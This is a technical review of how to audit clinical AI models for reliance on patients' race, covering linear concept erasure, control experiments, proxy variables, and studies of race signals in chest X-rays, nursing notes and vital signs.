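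With the original head, the auditor should measure how far individual predictions move and how many cross the treatment threshold, as well as the change in AUROC. If the disease is equally common and looks the same in both groups, the 0.5*r* term in head B only adds noise, so removing it improves AUROC. An auditor who looked only for a drop in AUROC would then miss that the head relied on race.

Retraining the head tests the representation more fairly, because the original head was fitted to representations from before erasure. It also makes the choice of eraser less important. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that any two linear erasers that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions once the auditor retrains a linear head without a penalty on its weights. With a penalty, or with the original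 head, the predictions will usually differ, so an audit of the original head should try more than one eraser.

However, when the head is retrained after race is removed, a proxy for race can hide the original head's reliance on it. Suppose the example includes a third number, *h*, which is +1 at one hospital and −1 at another of equal size, and that *r* is +1 for 90% of patients at the first hospital and 10% at the second. The disease is more common at the first hospital, so both *r* and *h* help to predict it. If the original head has weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 on *d*, *r* and *h*, it relies on race just as head B does. When the auditor deletes *r* and retrains, the new head can put weight on *h* instead and may predict the disease as well as before. The auditor would then measure no drop in performance, even though the original head relied on race.

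Linear erasure doesn't close this route. It replaces *h* with *h* − 0.8*r*, which has these values:

| Racial group | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = +1 | 0.2 (90% of group) | −1.8 (10%) |
| *r* = −1 | 1.8 (10%) | −0.2 (90%) |

Both racial groups now average 0, so a logistic-regression probe for race can do no better than a constant guess. But every patient from the first hospital still has a positive value and every patient from the second a negative one, so a retrained head can distinguish the hospitals. The two racial groups also still have different distributions, despite their equal averages. The new number is higher for a random patient with *r* = +1 than for a random patient with *r* = −1 in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of pairs.

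### Random directions as a control

Erasing race information may change predictions only because it damages the representation. The test therefore needs a comparison in which the auditor removes the same number of randomly chosen directions.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this control with BERT, a language model that predicts words. They removed several kinds of grammatical information by iterative projection, gave the result to BERT's original word-prediction layer, and compared its accuracy with the accuracy after random removal:

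| Information removed | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Words predicted before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

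The probe accurately detected the start of a phrase, but removing this information did not harm the model's predictions, so the word-prediction layer does not seem to use it. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

The dependency row shows why the control matters. Accuracy fell by 87 percentage points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it nearly as much. When the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 4.7% with either kind of removal. Under Elazar and colleagues' rule, if random removal does as much damage, there is no evidence that BERT uses dependency information. The result isn't evidence that BERT ignores dependencies either, because both removals left hardly anything to test.

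In another control that applies well to race, they gave the removed information back as an extra input and retrained the last layer. If accuracy recovers, losing that information is enough to explain the earlier drop. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for detailed parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependencies, so removing dependency information had also removed other information. An auditor of a clinical model can add recorded race to the erased representation, for this check only, and see whether the AUROC recovers.

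With two racial groups, linear erasure removes only one direction. Removing a random direction from the 768-dimensional space may be too weak a control, because patients often vary little along it. A better control is to shuffle the race labels and fit the eraser to them, as Sharma does with age and sex, since differences between random groups tend to follow the directions in which patients vary most.

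Some checks cannot fail. Weber and colleagues trained heads on chest X-ray representations, then used linear regression to relate the heads' outputs to patients' age, sex and race. With one model, being Black rather than White was associated with a 0.694 lower output for pleural effusion, which halves the predicted odds. After residualization, every such coefficient was exactly 0, with a *p*-value of 1. This was guaranteed because the outputs are weighted sums of the representation, and residualization had removed everything from it that a linear regression on these attributes could explain, including in the test data. The original coefficient doesn't measure reliance on race either, because the regression didn't adjust for whether patients had an effusion.

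The retrained heads' accuracy is more informative. Across findings in MIMIC, the average AUROC fell by 1.39% with that model, from 0.789, and by 0.14% with the other two. On CheXpert, it rose by 1.83% with one model. The heads therefore needed little of the linear information about age, sex and race. Because all three were removed at once, these results can't show how much of the change was due to race.

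### Race and heart failure in 230,697 chest X-rays

Kim and colleagues removed patient attributes one at a time, which allows race to be compared with the others. They used 230,697 frontal X-rays of 60,518 patients from MIMIC and 24 attributes: age, sex, body-mass index, race and 20 illnesses from the hospital's diagnosis codes. Six frozen encoders, none trained on these images, produced the representations. For each encoder, each attribute and each of ten X-ray findings, they trained a linear head, residualized the representation to remove the attribute, retrained the head with the same penalty, and recorded the loss in AUROC. This gave 1,440 measurements of the loss (24 × 10 × 6). For race they compared only Black and White patients, which left 182,084 images.

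| Attribute removed | AUROC for recovering it | Average erasure cost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 (0.013–0.023) |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 (0.012–0.018) |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.011 (0.010–0.012) |
| Anaemia | 0.672 | 0.009 (0.008–0.010) |
| Race | 0.830 | 0.0015 (0.0010–0.0020) |
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |

Race was easier to recover from the patient representations than heart failure, but removing it reduced predictive performance only a twelfth as much. Sex was the easiest to recover, and removing it barely reduced performance. Removing age, for which the team measured encoding on a different scale, reduced performance by 0.012. Race ranked 14th of the 24.

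The strength of the association between an attribute and the finding in the data was a better predictor of the drop in performance. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio. If 40% of patients with heart failure and 25% of other patients have an effusion, the odds are 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 and 0.25/0.75 = 0.33, so the odds ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means no association. The absolute value of the log odds ratio explained 50.6% of the variation among the 1,440 performance drops. An odds ratio of 2 rather than 1 was associated with an additional drop of about 0.02. Among the attributes with two categories, adding how well the encoder encoded the attribute explained only another 0.6% of the variation. The attributes' order of importance was nearly the same across encoders, with rank correlations of 0.97 or more between every pair.

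This makes sense, because an attribute doesn't help a head unless it is associated with what the head predicts. Heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid in and around the lungs, and several of the ten findings are these signs, so erasing heart failure also erases part of the findings themselves. The large drop in performance doesn't mean that the heads relied on a shortcut, and Kim and colleagues describe such drops as associations, not causal effects. A drop alone cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real sign of disease, so Sharma repeats the erasure among patients matched for age and sex.

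Race fits the pattern less well. Its average association with the findings was about as strong as that of age (0.237 against 0.226 on the logarithmic scale), but removing it reduced performance by only an eighth as much. Kim and colleagues explain that the association was concentrated in a few findings and came largely from other illnesses. Once race is removed, a retrained head can use those illnesses directly, much as the head in the example used the hospital. The small loss therefore shows that linear heads can predict these findings almost as well without the linear race signal, but the original heads may still have given that signal weight. The loss is also an average over ten findings, so it could be larger for one of them.

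The team then asked whether removing race would make the models more equal. For each finding they computed the AUROC separately for White, Black, Asian and other patients and subtracted the lowest from the highest. With three further encoders added, this gap averaged 0.069. They repeated the measurement on the six main encoders after removing race, heart conditions related to race (heart failure and atrial fibrillation), or both:

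| Removed | Average gap between racial groups |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.071 |
| Race | 0.070 |
| Heart conditions | 0.079 |
| Race and heart conditions | 0.079 |

Removing race hardly changed the gap, and removing the heart conditions widened it, apparently because the heads lost more useful information about some groups than others. In a separate test, removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered AUROC by 0.026 but had no systematic effect on the gaps by sex or age.

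Kim and colleagues also point out that the race gap was 30 to 75 times as large as the drop in performance from removing race. That comparison is weak evidence, much weaker than the direct test, because one number is a difference between groups and the other is an average over everybody. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because the highest of four scores minus the lowest is positive even if the groups differ only by chance, and some groups were small. Each group's AUROC, averaged over encoders and findings, was between 0.752 and 0.767. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in how common the findings are and how they look in each group, with some noise from the smaller groups.

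The removal was linear, and a neural network could still recover race from the residualized representations with an AUROC of 0.91, so a nonlinear head might use information that the linear heads could not. To check this, the team repeated the erasure for five attributes with a nonlinear method and a random-direction control. Erasing race or sex again reduced predictive performance the least, by about a fifth as much as erasing heart failure, but the reductions were no longer quite zero.

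The encoders were also frozen, whereas developers often adjust an encoder to the task. When the team adjusted one model this way, the variation between patients became concentrated in far fewer directions, and it is unknown whether the results for race would still hold after such a change. The main data come from one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016, where 60.5% of the images came from portable machines, which suggests that many patients were very sick. A limited check on X-rays from Stanford again found that removing race information had almost no effect and that the gap persisted. It could not test the other illnesses because that collection has no diagnosis codes.

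### Pruning shared numbers in cancer reports

*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment of this kind on text, which used 3,514,324 pathology reports on 1.08 million American cancer patients. A frozen network turned each report into 400 numbers. The team trained one set of decision trees to predict which of 70 parts of the body the cancer came from, and another to predict race. They listed the 50 most important numbers for each task and found 12 on both lists. When they deleted these 12 and retrained the cancer-site model, its accuracy fell by 0.07%.

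Shivanna and colleagues conclude that hospitals can use the representations "without significant demographic bias influencing the outcomes". The experiment supports the narrower claim that the site model doesn't need those 12 numbers.

The team calls the overlap of 12 numbers minimal, but two random lists of 50 out of 400 would share only about six. Those 12 numbers accounted for 40% of total importance in the site model and 6.5% in the race model, and the team took the 6.5% as reassuring. The 40% matters at least as much for judging whether the site prediction relies on race, because a number that carries only a little information about race can still make the prediction depend on race if it strongly affects that prediction.

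The deletion also did not remove race from the representation. After retraining, four other numbers appeared on both lists, and they accounted for 6.6% of importance in the race model, the same share as the original 12. This is another example of the substitution problem and agrees with the X-ray experiment by Santos and colleagues, in which deleting half the numbers barely affected how well a probe recovered demographic attributes.

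The race model was 84% accurate, no better than always guessing White, and it did badly on every minority group. A number's importance in this model is therefore a poor measure of how much information that number contains about race in those groups.

The results by group don't show that the model is unbiased either. Before pruning, the racial groups differed by an average of about 52 percentage points in the share of cancers that the model assigned to the correct site. This figure is unstable because some groups are very small, but pruning changed it by at most 0.7 points. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, changed by no more than 1.1 points for White, Black and Asian patients. It rose by about 2.1 points for Native American patients and fell by about 6.5 for the small "other" group. Elsewhere, the team describes the pruning more accurately as a stress test of one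 pathway for bias.

### What erasure leaves among patients with the same diagnosis

Even a perfect linear eraser can leave or create differences between groups among patients who have the same diagnosis. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that such differences are unavoidable when the attribute is associated with the diagnosis and a linear head can still predict the diagnosis from the erased representation.

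For example, suppose 40% of one racial group and 20% of another have a disease, and before erasure a head gives sick patients an average score of 1 and healthy patients an average of 0, whatever their race. The two groups then have average scores of 0.4 and 0.2. Linear erasure forces these averages to be equal. If the head still separates sick from healthy patients by one point in each group, it must score patients in the first group 0.2 points lower on average than patients in the second group with the same diagnosis.

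The size of this shift is the difference in disease rates times the distance between the scores of sick and healthy patients. In the CheXpert data that Glocker and colleagues used, 33% of Black patients' X-rays and 41% of White patients' showed an effusion, so the shift would be about 8% of that distance. The problem is therefore likely to be modest for most findings.

He and colleagues studied a much stronger association, and their attribute was not race. They used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand to predict pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which is a treatment for it. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. They compared LEACE with a variant of their own, TC-LEACE, which equalises the averages separately among images with and without a pneumothorax. The AUROCs with RAD-DINO's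 representations were:

| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, stronger of two classifiers | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. A linear probe for the tube, trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE, scored exactly 0.5, but the mathematics guarantees that score, so it does not show that the tube information was erased.

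The drop of 0.176 in the linear head's AUROC also shows that a loss of performance after erasure can overstate how much a model relies on the erased feature. The head did rely somewhat on chest tubes, because before erasure its AUROC was 0.063 higher for pneumothoraces with a tube than for those without. But LEACE over-corrected, and afterwards the AUROC was 0.194 lower for those with a tube. TC-LEACE avoided three quarters of the loss and hid the tube about as well within each diagnosis. Much of the drop under LEACE therefore came from suppressing the legitimate link between tube and disease. Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2020, when they suggested training each probe on examples from a single outcome class.

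Residualization made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis, raising a neural network's AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 over the unchanged representation, depending on the encoder. Most patients with a tube have a pneumothorax, so the average difference that the method subtracts from their representations includes signs of the disease. When two patients have the same diagnosis but only one has a tube, subtracting it from that patient's representation creates a new difference between them. Race is usually less closely tied to a diagnosis, but the same mechanism could have contributed to the 0.91 that Kim and colleagues measured after residualizing race.

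The medical evidence here comes from one pair of attributes, and each test set had only 34 images that showed a tube but no pneumothorax. He and colleagues therefore also tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in photographs of celebrities. Among photographs with the same label, LEACE left more than 90% of the recoverable information about the hidden attribute. TC-LEACE improved prediction only where the two attributes were strongly associated, and its average improvement across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

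A case built on another of their examples shows that erasing all linear and nonlinear information about race does not guarantee equal error rates across groups. Suppose half of each racial group has a disease, and a model is right about every patient in one group and wrong about every patient in the other. Half of each group then gets a positive prediction, so race cannot be inferred from the predictions alone, but all the errors are in one group. After erasing race, an auditor should train new race probes separately among patients with and without the diagnosis, including at least one nonlinear probe, and compare the groups' error rates.

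## Separating race from illness, clinical practice and image acquisition

Erasure shows whether predictions change when an auditor removes information associated with recorded race, but it doesn't identify that information. A classifier that recovers race from a chest X-ray may be detecting enlarged hearts, the use of a portable machine in one emergency department, or the younger age of one group of patients. An auditor can distinguish these possibilities by holding one constant at a time and measuring how well the classifier still recovers race.

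### Sources of a race signal and how to check them

| Possible source | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | One group has more heart failure, or more severe heart failure | Match or reweight on diagnosis and severity |
| Age and sex | One group is younger | Match on both |
| Hospital | The groups attend different hospitals | Probe within one hospital |
| Image acquisition | Staff X-ray one group more often with a portable machine | Stratify by view, scanner and exposure |
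| Measurement error | A device reads too high on darker skin | Replace it with a more accurate measurement |
| Staff's writing | Nurses mention husbands more often for one group | Compare similar patients, or delete words and probe again |

Suppose that 40% of Black patients and 20% of White patients have heart failure, and that a representation encodes heart failure status but nothing else related to race. In a random pair of one Black and one White patient, only the Black patient has heart failure 32% of the time, and both have the same status 56% of the time. Counting ties as half, a probe for race therefore reaches an AUROC of 0.32 + 0.56/2 = 0.60.

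Stratifying means computing the AUROC separately among patients with and without heart failure. Matching means pairing each Black patient with a White patient of the same heart-failure status and dropping the White patients left over. Reweighting means keeping every patient but counting each White patient with heart failure twice and each White patient without it as three quarters of a patient, so that heart failure is equally common in both groups. All three lower the AUROC to 0.50 in this example. If a real probe's AUROC fell only from 0.70 to 0.68, heart failure would explain little of the signal.

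Probing within one hospital is a form of stratifying that also removes unrecorded differences between hospitals, such as coding habits, but not differences between wards.

These checks control only for what is in the record. Patients matched on a diagnosis can still differ in its severity, as may have happened in the study by Cajas and colleagues.

Each variable an auditor controls for leaves fewer comparable patients. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* compared false-positive rates between racial groups in 117 chest X-ray models. The difference was significant in 114 models when patients were compared within the same hospital, in 102 when they were also matched on X-ray view, and in 88 when they were matched on age as well. View and age may explain part of the difference, but smaller groups also make it harder to detect. For AUROC, the racial difference needed for significance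 rose from 0.066 when controlling for hospital alone to 0.143 with all three variables. An auditor should therefore report the size of the remaining difference with an uncertainty interval.

### Nursing notes and biased treatment decisions

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of patients' race in nurses' notes. They used 668,768 notes on 28,032 MIMIC patients and about 3.6 million notes on 29,807 patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York. All the patients were recorded as Black or White. To redact the notes, they trained a classifier on word counts, reviewed its most predictive words, and deleted those that named race, such as "African" and "Caucasian". From the Columbia notes, they also deleted neighbourhoods, area codes and hospital names.

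The best model tested recovered race from the remaining words in all of a patient's notes with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. The AUROC was 0.80 and 0.76 among patients with diabetes, and 0.77 and 0.76 among those with obesity. It stayed above 0.70 in every illness group and hospital unit examined, so no single illness or unit among them explains the signal.

| Kind of word | Predicted Black | Predicted White |
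|---|---|---|
| Illness | sickle, asthma, hypertension | hypothyroidism |
| Skin | mongolian | reddened, pale, bruising |
| Personal life | baptist, bible | husband, kosher, russian |

"Mongolian" had by far the largest weight of any word in the Boston data. It presumably comes from "Mongolian spot", an older name for a birthmark common in babies with darker skin, and the data included newborns. The redaction had therefore left in something close to a description of skin colour.

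Sickle-cell disease and asthma are more common among Black patients, so they help to predict race, as expected. The words for redness and bruising are more worrying, because nurses should note these signs in every patient and may be missing them on dark skin. Adam and colleagues could not test this because they had only the notes and could not examine the patients.

They did stratify by marital status to check one difference in how the notes were written. More of the White women were married, which could explain why nurses mentioned husbands more often for White patients. But among married women, the notes still mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. The word "difficult" appeared in the notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of White patients. Part of that gap came from "difficult stick", which means a vein is hard to find, but "very difficult" was also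 somewhat more common for Black patients (4.9% against 3.9%).

Deleting the common skin words lowered the Boston AUROC from 0.83 to 0.76, and deleting the 25 words most strongly associated with each race lowered it to 0.73. The remaining signal is spread over many weaker cues, so deleting a longer list of words would not remove it.

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten patients from redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. Their accuracy is hard to compare with the model's because the team chose four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it misclassified and two for which its prediction was uncertain. The model would therefore have done poorly on these ten notes too. The best model also used all of a patient's notes, not just one.

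A simulation then tested whether a new model would learn biased treatment decisions from such notes. The team randomly assigned an imaginary condition to half of a group of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults, and simulated treating eligible Black patients less often than eligible White ones. They trained a logistic regression to predict treatment from the redacted notes and the condition. When the treatment rates differed by 10 percentage points, for example 80% and 70%, the model's recommendations differed by 3 points. When the treatment rates differed by 30 points, the recommendations differed by nearly 10.

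The gap shrinks because the notes identify race imperfectly. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a patient is White at 67% for the average White patient and 33% for the average Black patient. If 80% of White patients and 70% of Black patients are treated, the model would predict treatment for 0.67 × 80 + 0.33 × 70, or 76.7%, of the White patients and 73.3% of the Black patients.

Among eligible patients, health did not affect who got treated, so the model's recommendations could differ by race only because the notes carried information about race. The label caused the model to rely on the race information it encoded. Matching patients on illness would not have helped, since the condition was already equally common in both groups. Because the treatment was invented, the simulation cannot show how often real models behave this way.

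### Vital signs and the devices that measure them

Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, tried to recover race from only four vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. Their eICU data covered 10,763 intensive-care stays, 9,215 by White patients, 1,066 by Black patients and 482 by Hispanic patients. They matched Black with White patients on admission diagnosis, gender, age and APACHE IV, a standard score of how ill a patient is. The matching left 844 patients in each group and discarded more than 90% of the White patients.

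XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, predicted race in the matched group with an AUROC of 0.74. The team had allowed matched patients' ages to differ by up to five years, and the Black patients were still typically younger (59 years against 63). When the team repeated the analysis with exact age matching, the AUROC was 0.78, so age does not explain the result.

The team then varied which measurements the model received:

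| Input | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| All four vital signs | 0.74 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen from a pulse oximeter | 0.72 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen from an arterial line | 0.60 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure from an arm cuff | 0.64 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure from an arterial line | 0.63 |
| How often staff took the measurements | 0.57 |
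| Only values measured invasively | 0.64 |

A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin to estimate the oxygen in the blood, and skin colour affects the reading. The typical reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients. The arterial line, a tube placed in an artery, gave 97.6% and 97.4%. Switching from the oximeter to the arterial line lowered the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.60. Both devices measured the same quantity in the same patients, so the drop is strong evidence that much of the signal was measurement error. The arm cuff made no such difference.

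Some signal remained even without the oximeter. Velichkovska and colleagues suggest that APACHE IV may be calibrated differently across racial groups, in which case patients matched on their scores could still differ in how ill they were. Doctors' decisions about who gets an arterial line could also contribute, as could differences between the database's 208 hospitals, because the team did not match patients by hospital.

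The team reports similar results among patients with particular illnesses, except for heart failure, where the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.57. High blood pressure looks like a second exception, at 0.60 to 0.62. The scores varied considerably between cross-validation folds, so neither drop proves that these illnesses account for the signal.

Logistic regression scored 0.61 on all the vital signs but 0.73 on the subset with the pulse oximeter, so it missed part of the signal in the full data.

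### Views, exposure and cropped X-rays

A frontal chest X-ray can be posteroanterior (PA), where the beam enters through the back of a patient who is usually standing, or anteroposterior (AP), where it enters through the front, often from a portable machine at the bedside. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that the AP share in one collection was 75.9% for White, 72.1% for Asian, 68.9% for Black and 66.1% for Hispanic patients.

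A classifier given only the view would separate White from Black patients in this collection with an AUROC of about 0.535. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) nevertheless found that technical settings, including the view, contribute substantially to the recognition of race. The view may matter more when combined with other settings, such as exposure, or in other hospitals.

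Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, found that race could be predicted from only the number of pixels at each brightness level, without their positions. The shape of the ribs or heart is therefore not necessary for the prediction. But the result does not show that the signal comes from the imaging equipment, because brightness depends on the patient's body as well as on exposure and image processing.

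*RadDiff* (2026) describes a system that puts the differences between two sets of radiology images into words. Its developers applied it to images from White and Asian patients whose race a classifier had predicted with more than 95% confidence, and concluded that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction. The descriptions can suggest what to test next, but they cannot show that these factors are the main drivers. That would require removing the suspected cues and measuring how much worse race prediction becomes. Selecting the most confident predictions also favours patients with unusually strong cues.

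*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reports an experiment of that kind. Its authors trained a DenseNet to detect disease in MIMIC's X-rays, froze it, and trained a new head to predict race. They repeated this after three changes to the images. Masking hid everything except the lungs and a margin around them, cropping cut the image to a rectangle around the lungs, and a method called CLAHE evened out the contrast in small tiles. They then tested the models on MIMIC and, without retraining, on CheXpert:

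| Images | Race, MIMIC | Race, CheXpert | Disease, MIMIC | Disease, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropped | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Contrast evened out | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

The paper recommends cropping because it reduced racial encoding while barely changing disease detection. However, race was as easy to recover from the cropped MIMIC images as from the unchanged ones. The reduction appeared only in CheXpert, the second hospital's dataset, where the race head had been trained on Boston data. Cropping may have made the head transfer less well without removing race from the representation. An auditor would have to train a new race probe on the CheXpert representations to tell whether cropping removed racial information there.

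Masking had little effect within MIMIC either, so the lungs and their immediate surroundings are enough to recover race at this level.

Even the unchanged images in this study gave an AUROC of only 0.64, compared with about 0.78 for the frozen disease model of Glocker and colleagues. The study used one frontal image per patient and a MIMIC test set chosen so that each of 11 findings had the same number of positive cases in every racial group. The lower score is consistent with the idea that illness and image acquisition normally supply part of the signal. But the study also included Hispanic patients and trained its model differently, so we can't tell from this comparison how large that part is.

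### When a disease resembles the attribute

Sharma distinguishes two reasons why erasing an attribute might make a retrained head worse at detecting a disease, using age and glaucoma as an example. The first is a shortcut. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, so a head may predict it more often for eyes that look older. The second is an overlap. Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and if they change it in similar ways, erasing the signs of age also erases some signs of glaucoma.

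Comparing people of the same age can show whether the head was using age as a shortcut or whether age overlaps with the signs of glaucoma in the representation. Within such a group, looking old doesn't help to identify who has glaucoma, so if the head was using a shortcut, erasing age should not make its predictions worse. If there is an overlap, erasing age would still make them worse, because it would also damage the signs of the disease.

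Sharma first applied ordinary erasure, removing one direction for sex and one for being 60 or older from the representations of frozen models, and then retrained a linear head. The AUROC fell in all 12 cases, which covered three models for each of two retinal datasets and two chest X-ray findings.

Sharma then took the patients with the disease in random order and paired each with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differed by at most two years, using no healthy patient twice. In the paired data, age and sex barely predict the diagnosis. Sharma trained a new head on only these patients and repeated the erasure.

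As a control for the damage that any erasure does, Sharma gave every patient the age and sex of another, randomly chosen patient, erased the directions that these false attributes produced, and averaged the loss over 20 such shuffles. Subtracting this average from the loss under the real attributes gives the excess cost:

excess cost = (AUROC lost with real age and sex) − (average AUROC lost with shuffled age and sex)

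For example, in one model of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), erasing the real attribute lowered the score by 0.0076 among patients matched only on age, and erasing shuffled versions lowered it by 0.0016 on average, so the excess was about 0.006. At an early layer of another model, erasing age and sex lowered the score by 0.023 among matched patients, about the same as erasing the shuffled attributes (0.024). Without the shuffled control, that drop would have looked like a strong overlap.

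Finally, Sharma repeated everything with 20 different random pairings. The result counts as an overlap if the excess is above zero in at least 18 pairings and averages at least 0.001. Because the pairings reuse the same patients, agreement among them shows that the result is stable but doesn't establish statistical significance.

### Glaucoma and enlarged hearts

Sharma used 87 eyes with glaucoma and 333 healthy eyes from PAPILA, a collection of retinal photographs. The healthy people are younger, so age predicts the diagnosis because of how the data were put together. The cardiomegaly data contained 1,496 patients with an enlarged heart and 8,000 with no finding.

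| Data and model | Cost, all patients | Excess, matched on age | Excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, RETFound | 0.057 | −0.017 | not tested |
| PAPILA, DINOv2 | 0.090 | −0.003 | not tested |
| PAPILA, Dual-IFM | 0.032 | −0.010 | not tested |
| Cardiomegaly, RAD-DINO | 0.016 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| Cardiomegaly, DINOv2-B | 0.026 | 0.006 | below 0.001 |
| Cardiomegaly, DINOv2-L | 0.023 | 0.008 | below 0.001 |

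On PAPILA, the loss in performance disappeared once Sharma matched 79 pairs on age. The heads could still detect glaucoma in these pairs, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80, so the matching had not removed the disease signal. Sharma concludes that age was a shortcut.

For cardiomegaly, matching on age left a small excess in at least 18 of the 20 pairings for every model. The excess vanished when Sharma also matched on sex, so it came from a difference in the sex mix. An auditor who matched only on age would have wrongly concluded that an enlarged heart resembles an ageing one. The same mistake is possible when testing for race, because any characteristic that the auditor erases but doesn't match on can produce an excess that looks biological.

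Sharma added artificial overlap to check whether the test would detect a real one. In the cardiomegaly data, shifting the representations of sick patients along the age direction produced an excess of 0.010 for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation and 0.024 for half. Sharma also made age a stronger shortcut for glaucoma in another retinal dataset by choosing younger healthy patients. The ordinary performance loss from erasure nearly doubled, from 0.030 to 0.058 in RETFound, while the excess after age matching barely changed, from 0.006 to 0.005.

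Two other planted cases show the test's limits. In the first, a pure age shortcut, the test wrongly indicated an overlap in three of six trials with one model. The false excess was as large as 0.005, so Sharma ignores smaller excesses. In the second, Sharma defined the "disease" by a patient's position along the age direction. This should be an overlap, but the test showed no excess because the retrained head reconstructed the erased information from related numbers. Finding no excess is therefore weaker evidence than finding one.

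PAPILA is also too small for a precise answer. At another layer of DINOv2, performance in one set of 79 pairs dropped by 0.001, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.033, so a modest overlap could easily go undetected.

Sharma uses "shortcut" to mean that the head benefited from the association between the attribute and the diagnosis. In PAPILA, that association is an accident of how participants were recruited and would mislead a screening programme. Where a disease really is more common in older people, using age can improve predictions, though whether a model should use it is a separate question.

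A simpler version of the test needs only the model's scores. Among healthy eyes in PAPILA, age had a correlation of 0.26 with the glaucoma score from RETFound's frozen representation. After Sharma adapted part of RETFound to the task, the correlation rose to between 0.47 and 0.50, although the overall AUROC stayed at about 0.83. An audit of the frozen model would have missed this change, so auditors should test the version that a hospital will use.

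### What a race version would need

Sharma tested age and sex, not race. The retinal datasets do not record ethnicity, so nobody could use them to run the same test for race. We cannot tell from this result whether the drop in performance that other studies measured after erasing race came from a shortcut.

A race version would pair each sick patient with a healthy patient of the same recorded race, so that race could not help identify the sick one. The vital-signs study instead paired Black patients with White patients to find out what the race signal consisted of.

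The pairs would also have to match on age, sex, hospital, scanner and view as far as possible, because race is correlated with all of these. Sharma acknowledges that the published test did not control for site or device. The auditor should create the control by shuffling race only within each hospital, as in the test of same-race neighbours, so that the excess over the control does not include the effect of hospital alone.

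The small number of Black patients would be a serious obstacle. If 7% of patients are Black, as in the CheXpert data that Gichoya's team used, 1,494 pairs would include only about 105 pairs of Black patients, before any matching on scanner or view. The auditor would also have to repeat the planted cases with race, because the 0.005 limit comes from experiments with age.

An overlap would be harder to interpret for race than for age, because ageing changes the body, whereas recorded race is a social category. Suppose untreated high blood pressure has slightly enlarged the hearts of many Black patients, including some whom radiologists did not diagnose with cardiomegaly. The race direction would then include heart size, and erasing that direction would make cardiomegaly harder to detect even in matched pairs. The overlap would be caused by unequal treatment of blood pressure, not by a biological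 property of race.

### Editing the race signal in an X-ray

An auditor can change the image instead of the representation and rerun the whole model. In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) built a generator to do this from CheXpert and MIMIC images. It compresses an X-ray into a list of numbers, shifts those numbers to remove information about race, and draws a new X-ray for a chosen race label (Asian, Black or White). The auditor gives the versions to a diagnostic model and uses a paired statistical test to check whether the model's predictions depend on the label.

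The team evaluated the test on 100 disease classifiers per dataset, ten versions each of ten network designs. The test flagged 96.3% of the strongly biased classifiers on CheXpert and 95.7% on MIMIC. Among the least biased, it flagged 15.3% and 14.7%, about three times the 5% allowed by the chosen significance level if race had no effect on these classifiers. Some of these flags may be correct, since this group included classifiers whose predictions changed in some cases.

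These rates depend on an uncertain reference measure of bias. Nobody has a real X-ray of the same patient with a different race, so the team estimated each classifier's bias with representations from the team's own generator. If the generator mixes race with something else, the test and the reference can both be wrong in the same way.

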